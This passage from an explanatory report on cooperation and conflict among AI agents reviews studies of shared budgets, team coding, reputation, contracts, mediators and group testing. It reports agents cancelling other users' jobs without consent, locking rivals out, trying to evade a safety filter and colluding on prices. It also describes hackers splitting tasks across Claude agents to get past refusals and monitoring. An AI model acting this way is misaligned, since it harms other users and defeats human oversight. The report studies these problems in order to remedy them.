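| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Gemini and Grok agents both reached the fund's target every time, but the Grok agents kept contributing after that and gave away most of what they were trying to protect. The two models would score equally on a benchmark that measured only success rates.

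When Huynh and colleagues separately asked the Claude, Gemini and GPT models which option paid more, the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions barely changed. Understanding the task was not enough to change what they did. Risk aversion could explain contributing at a 10% risk of losing everything, but not at zero risk. The instructions had not stated the player's goal. When the researchers added that only the agent's own payoff mattered, the Claude and Gemini models almost stopped contributing at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

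Groups that mixed different models exposed a weakness in predicting other agents. Qwen3-235B usually contributed two units a round and then nothing in the last round. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent that each contribute two units a round have 108 units after nine rounds. If the Qwen agent then contributes nothing, the group finishes at 118, two units short of the target. Groups like this succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, though Gemini alone never failed. Two more units from any Gemini agent would have covered the gap. Groups with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok in place of Gemini tended to reach the target because they had already contributed more than their share, which looks wasteful among copies of one model but can protect against an unreliable partner.

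The study used five models, one from each developer, and most are cheap models that companies might run in large numbers. It therefore provides little evidence about whether stronger models would adapt better. It does show that a high rate of cooperation among copies of a model is weak evidence that the model will cooperate sensibly with others.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used newer models and more realistic work. It compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents, one for each user. Agents in a team could message one another. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, patients with urgent needs called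 a fully booked clinic, and in the fourth, personal assistants arranged a joint food order or trip.

The separate agents did worse in all four. The next table shows the results for two Claude models. Scores in the first two tests are shares of the best achievable value, and scores in the third are the share of patients handled successfully.

| Test | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
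|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth test, the coordinator met the request the researchers were tracking, such as one user's wish to order only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Opus 5 is the stronger model, and its teams beat Sonnet 5's in all three rows. But Opus 5 still did worse when the work was split among separate agents. With a shared budget, a team of Opus 5 agents did about as well as one Sonnet 5 agent working for everyone. Without messages, the teams got only 7% and 2% of the best achievable value.

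The coordinator has an advantage partly because it can see and rank everyone's requests. An agent loyal to one user can't see them all and isn't instructed to put another user's job first. But much of the loss on the budget test was waste that helped no user. Teams used tokens on jobs that never finished, and in larger teams most agents never did anything. The share of agents that acted at some point fell from 66% with four users to 10% with sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

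Some agents took matters into their own hands. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because somebody was at least setting priorities. The score therefore rewards behaviour that most users would object to, and a developer who trained agents on it might teach them to cancel their colleagues' work. (A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against people's.)

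In the clinic tests, some failures came from poor communication and others from agents not acting on what they knew. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 93% of the time, 4 points behind the coordinator. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams fell to 57%, while the coordinator still succeeded 93% of the time. In 57% of Opus 5's failures with scattered facts, the agent handling the patient knew everything it needed. Many of Opus 5's failures came from booking an urgent patient on a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (69.5%), though they could still read shared patient notes.

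Because the causes differed, the remedies did too.

| Test | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value | Beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen |
| Merging code | A lead, the order of priority and a cut-off | 97% of the best value for both Claude models |
| Clinic | Stricter rules on same-day booking and acting on information | Opus 5 rose to 95% and Sonnet 5 to 92% |
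| Personal assistants | No checkout until the agent has read its messages | Rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 45.5% for simply trying again |

The user's request had nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it before paying. Letting only a lead agent check out worked no better than trying again, because a lead can also pay too early. With the clinic's rules, the teams scored higher than the coordinator, although the coordinator's scores come from runs without those rules.

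None of these remedies required a better model, but they do require somebody with the authority to appoint a lead or change the platform. Colleagues in one laboratory have such a person, while agents working for strangers usually don't. A lead that ranks jobs by value also needs agents to report those values honestly, even though their users all want to come first. The test didn't cover that problem because the simulated users described their jobs truthfully.

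### Where capability helps

Capability seems to help most with work that agents can divide. When Anthropic had 45 agents search open-source software for security flaws, a team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 and a team of the less capable Opus 4.8 found 41. Agents could share tools and specialise, but if one missed a flaw, that didn't spoil another's work. Much of the gain came from each agent being better at the task. In the parts of the code that both searched, the Mythos Preview team and Mythos Preview agents working independently found flaws at a similar cost. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the two methods also complemented each other.

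Models have improved less steadily at work in which each part depends on the others. In Anthropic's game-building teams, clashes between the older models' agents got much worse as teams grew from 10 agents to 80. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while regularly editing files that other agents had also written. It was the newest model tested, but from a less powerful line than Mythos Preview, whose agents had mostly worked separately. Collaboration therefore improved with how recent the model was more than with its general ability, plausibly because of changes in training. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

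*CooperBench* (2026) found that agents cooperating on code did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. According to the benchmark's documentation on Mintlify, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. The documentation attributes 42% of the failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. Messages between agents reduced conflicting code changes but did not reduce failures overall.

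The newest models seem to lose less performance when they work in teams. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 with single agents on a coding benchmark, at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons. These teams had a lead agent that handed out the work, while CooperBench's pairs were equals, so the difference in results may be due as much to organisation as to capability.

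A team of agents can complete its task well and still do harm that its score doesn't measure. Anthropic built simulated consultancies and software firms, and found that teams of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found no clear trend in the gap between teams and single agents as models became more capable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system and more likely to treat a problem as another agent's responsibility. Asking them to criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety did, and so did having the coordinating agent write a safety specification.

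Capability therefore improves joint outcomes fairly dependably when agents share a goal and are held back by mistakes. Stronger models agree to fewer loss-making deals, for example, and the strongest model tested was far better at pooling scattered facts. The evidence is much less consistent when agents compete for something scarce or can leave the effort to others. Mythos 5 made peace in nearly all its disputes over incompatible tasks, but it often locked its rivals out first. o3 didn't share even though it understood how to, and Opus 5 agents wasted most of a common budget even though they were well behaved.

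The job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded with requests is the clearest case where skill alone can't help. Each agent had a reason to ask for a slot more often than the others, and a more capable agent could write a program that asks faster. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but notes that this depends on their instructions and their inclination to collaborate. A limit on how often each agent may ask would work even if the agents were neither instructed nor inclined to collaborate.

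## Which rules and institutions limit exploitation and escalation

A limit on requests would do nothing about an agent that takes payment and disappears, or one that mistakes a rival's precaution for an attack. Those problems need other remedies, and most of them depend on an institution that no single agent can provide. (Inside one organisation, the team leads, sharing bonuses and message checks of the last section do some of this work.)

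### Identity and reputation

A reputation system discourages cheating by recording each agent's conduct and showing the record to its next partner, so an agent that defects now loses deals later. This works only if identities last. An agent that can start again under a new name loses no more from a bad record than it gives up to get the new name. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3. If a new identity takes only 1 of those points, the agent can cheat each cooperating partner once and still get 1 point more than it would by cooperating. Partners can protect themselves by trusting newcomers less, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

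An agent can also praise itself under other names. Reid and colleagues describe a Sybil attack in which one agent registers four identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with the fourth. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person may run many agents honestly, so this doesn't prove manipulation, but a system that counted endorsements would be easy to fool there.

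The remedy is to tie each agent to a verified person or company and treat all agents with the same owner as one participant. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. But on the open internet, nobody issues identities that most agents would accept, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been withdrawn.

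Even an accurate record won't deter an agent that is waiting to cheat on one big deal. If honest trade earns an agent 3 points a round, mutual defection earns it 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a good reputation is worth 18 points in future rounds. The agent does better by cheating on any deal where that would gain it more than 18 points. A platform could limit the damage by capping the size of deals for agents with short records.

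### Checking facts and terms

Some disputes start from a misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues imagine two agents agreeing on an order for 18 units of coffee, to arrive on "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent means 18 crates on 3 July. Each will later think the other broke the agreement. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared vocabulary, and having both agents state the terms for their principals to review before the deal closes. The agents would have to spell the terms out, because if both just repeated the ambiguous date, their statements would match without revealing the misunderstanding.

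When an agent has a reason to lie, the other side needs proof of its claims. Cryptographic methods let a buyer's agent prove that the buyer has enough money without revealing the balance, so the seller doesn't learn the most the buyer could spend. This works for facts that a trusted party, such as a bank, has recorded. No such record can show how long a buyer is willing to hold out, or that an agent won't use its watchdog program to lock everyone else out.

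### Contracts and mediators

If an agent might break a promise, a contract can add a penalty for breaking it. Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma sign a contract that fines anyone who defects F points. Against a cooperator, defecting brings 5 − F and cooperating brings 3, so cooperating is better when F is above 2. Against a defector, defecting brings 1 − F and cooperating brings 0, so cooperating is better when F is above 1.

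| Fine | Payoff from defecting against a cooperator (cooperating pays 3) | Payoff from defecting against a defector (cooperating pays 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

A fine of 2.5 makes cooperation the best response to either move. A fine of 1.5 turns the game into Chicken, because each player now does best to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. A player that can commit to defecting then gets 3.5, so a fine that is too small can reward aggression. (The thresholds stay the same if the fine goes to the other player.)

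Imperfect enforcement raises the fine needed to deter defection. If the enforcer catches a quarter of defections, the fine must exceed 8. If it catches 80% but also wrongly fines 10% of cooperators, the fine must exceed 2/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 2.9, and cooperators then lose an average of about 0.3 a round to mistaken fines.

An agent has no savings, so a fine has to fall on its principal or come out of a deposit. A smart contract, which is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, can hold the deposit, but it can act only on information it receives. The agent must also have had the authority to sign. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel, but any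 right to cancel makes the promise less binding.

A mediator can achieve the same result without fines. Each agent may let the mediator move for it under a published plan. For example, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for any agent that delegates alone. Under this plan, if the other agent delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. If the other agent acts alone, an agent gets as much by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never the worse choice, provided the mediator sticks to its plan and is able to make the move, which is easy for an auction bid but much harder for a year of joint research.

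### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same models. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
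- a public goods game for three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name prices from $2 to $5 and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing together again after each round, and they saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent saw its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediators and contracts, every agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning design. The contracts set payments between players that depended on their moves.

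The study ran every match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, a score of 0 is what agents earn if all defect, and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not available |
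| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. Contracts worked best and reputation worst. Repetition and mediators fell in between, but their order is less certain because their margins of error (0.14 and 0.08) overlap. Once successful models had spread, the three leading mechanisms worked about equally well, so much of the difference between them came from weaker models. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move but then picked a move at random to "stay unpredictable".

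Theory doesn't predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, as in ordinary repeated play, so the agents still have to find the cooperative one.

Agents mostly did not cooperate under reputation systems. Outside the Gemini models, they defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so many records began with a defection. Models also defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected, and an agent that punishes a cheat this way gets a defection on its own record. A fuller record should have shown that the punishment was deserved, but it made results worse. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Reputation also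 worked better when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts, so the models were probably not weighing the future value of a good reputation.

Contracts raised the total payoff more than they evened out the shares. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is possible only by collecting payments or by defecting against cooperators. GPT-4o averaged 0.45 and Claude 0.56, although Claude's figure has a wide margin of error. In these games, enforcement was automatic and perfect, and nobody could dispute what counted as defecting. Real contracts will be enforced less reliably and will be more open to dispute.

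### Arbitration, permissions and limits

The coding agents that fought over which language a program should use could not have signed a contract beforehand, because they didn't know they had rivals. The owner of a shared system can prepare for such clashes. Reid and colleagues recommend naming an arbitrator in advance and setting rules of evidence and a period in which either side can cancel. The arbitrator needs records that neither side can alter, so each organisation signs a log of what its own agents did. These procedures move at human speed, so they suit a disputed invoice better than a fight in which agents delete one another's work within seconds.

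Narrow permissions act faster because they remove the means of fighting. If only a program's owner can install a new version, agents that clash over the program can only leave proposals for someone to read. An operator can set quotas or prices for resources that agents use up, such as computing time or requests, and add circuit breakers that slow or pause all agents when total use passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't stay just below it.

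A forced delay between decision and action can also calm an escalating conflict by slowing both sides' reactions, the k and l in Richardson's equations, to a pace that a person can match. But the agents must be unable to disable or evade the safeguard. The Mythos 5 agents that fought over a shared directory tried to evade a safety filter they only imagined, so others may resist a real one. When trouble spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying.

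### Carrying out a conflict in a less harmful form

Bargaining will still fail sometimes, but principals can agree in advance on a less harmful way for it to fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, the commissions back their demands with armies, and if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

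The two parliaments could instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands.

| Demands | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
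| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the first row changes. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, so the chance of a clash is 1 in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know that probability, because the new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement, a change of instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off however the representatives would have played. Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's, or one of them could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

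Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the two sides may each expect to win, in which case no agreement on who gets the desert looks like an improvement to both. They extend safe Pareto improvements to include partial improvements and payments. In their version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. The drivers agree that if both dare, a lottery decides whether they crash (5 chances in 12) or both swerve, for an average loss of 2. Payments adjust the other outcomes so that every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which preserves the structure of the game and makes nobody worse off.

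The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two ways to limit the damage from such conflict. In one, the agents bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and abide by its result. In the other, a principal gives its agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that the agent cares about slightly more than its real goal. An extorter will then threaten the surrogate goal, and the principal loses nothing important if the extorter carries out the threat.

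Making conflict less damaging may encourage tougher demands. If the two commissions acted on the real payoffs in the last column, demanding the desert would always be the better choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an agent join only if its counterpart makes the same demands it would have made without the agreement. Checking this means verifying what the counterpart would have done in a situation that never arose. Agents may also prefer different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem the method was meant to avoid. Early decisions could also rule the method out. For example, a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval also forbids it to adopt a surrogate goal when nobody is available to approve.

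A more basic difficulty is that Oesterheld and Conitzer assume representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way, but current language models often don't. An instruction to reason in English could more than double Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate in Touchent's nuclear game. An agent this sensitive to wording might make quite different demands in a simulated war than in a real one, and the guarantee would then fail. Researchers could easily test this by giving models both versions of a game and comparing their demands.

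### Testing agents in groups

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time. Anderson argues that these tests miss a great deal, because safe agents don't always make a safe group. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude divide the work into pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each piece looked harmless on its own, so refusals and monitoring both failed. Yet in August 2026, the only group evaluations Anderson found in developers' system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and a few basic capability tests for Opus 5.

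Group testing before release would put a new model among copies of itself, other companies' models and at least one agent built to cheat. A developer can't test every group, because 20 models give 8,855 possible groups of four even if the instructions stay the same. It would have to test a sample, concentrating on the partners its model is likely to meet. Rival firms also won't disclose their agents' instructions, so Reid and colleagues propose shared test environments that several organisations can enter or, failing that, less realistic simulated counterparts.

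Such a test can reveal that a group of agents is able to collude, but passing it doesn't prove that they never will. The results also go out of date as the other agents change. Anderson adds that using another model to penalise bad behaviour in training can teach agents to hide that behaviour if it still earns a high reward.

### The Australian framework

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute set out a framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share, since that determines who can apply a remedy.

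| Setting | Who sets the rules | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | A company's coding agents | Good methods for testing the whole system |
| Several organisations with agreed terms | The participants or a platform | Pricing agents in an online marketplace | Test environments open to several firms |
| Open internet | Nobody, though some agents adopt voluntary standards | A personal agent dealing with unfamiliar sites | Trusted identities, reputations and a way to halt failures across platforms |

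Under the framework, organisations whose agents operate on the open internet should treat every counterpart as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems, and should either restrict what their agents can do or deal only through infrastructure they trust. A company can enter this setting without noticing. Its customer service agent may be built for people, but it starts dealing with other agents as soon as customers send their own, and the company has no sure way to tell when that happens.

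The framework maps controls but doesn't recommend policies or measure how well the controls work, and few of them have been tested in a comparison like CoopEval's. Its most useful point for governments is that the missing pieces in the last row are public goods. A trusted issuer of identities would help every honest agent, but no company has enough to gain from building one alone.

### Human command and arms control

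Military agents can't appeal to a platform or a court, so states would have to agree on limits themselves. Fujimoto and Benz take nuclear arms control as their model and discuss a proposal to ban autonomous weapons that operate independently of people. Such a ban may achieve little, because a commander with only seconds to approve a machine's suggestion would technically comply with it. The US military's plan for joint command uses AI to analyse information and speed up commanders' decisions, and is meant to connect with nuclear command.

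Verifying compliance with limits on AI is harder still. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no instrument that can determine from a model's weights whether it will escalate a conflict, and a state could replace the software after they left. AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate, and private companies lead its development. Established treaties can also lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

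Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for binding limits and point to confidence-building measures, in which states tell one another about their military AI without promising to restrict it. This addresses misread intent, one of Fearon's causes of war, and requires little of states. They also mention a more drastic idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI. That relies on a threat of early attack, so a state that overestimated its rival's progress could start the conflict it wanted to deter.

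### Help for cartels and threats

The main objection to tools for commitment and coordination is that they work just as well for harmful agreements. An enforceable contract would have held the vending-machine cartel together. In the earlier calculation, undercutting gained a seller $38.10 on the first day, so a daily fine of $39 would have made it unprofitable, even for sellers that ignored future profits. A mediator could also have set all three prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their findings could assist collusion.

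An agent that can bind itself can also make threats believable, even when carrying them out would harm it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that letting agents read one another's decision procedures can make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, though it also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

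This is a good reason to be selective. Quotas, narrow permissions and checks that both sides mean the same date do little to help a cartel. Courts already refuse to enforce agreements to fix prices. A platform that enforces agents' contracts could do the same if it reviews them for harm to people outside the deal. Smart contracts on a public network get no such review. Platforms could also enforce only commitments that the other side has accepted, which would exclude threats.

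Detection will still be necessary, but colluding firms have no incentive to help because they keep the profits. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that a marketplace's terms require every seller to monitor its agents' messages and reasoning, while the marketplace watches for prices that move together. Honest sellers with the same costs also move their prices together, so these price movements can justify an investigation but not a penalty.

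Withholding contracts and mediators altogether would be a poor defence, because Anthropic's sellers matched their prices without either. It would also leave the buyer and supplier who disagree about a delivery of coffee without an enforceable agreement, for which they have no comparable substitute.
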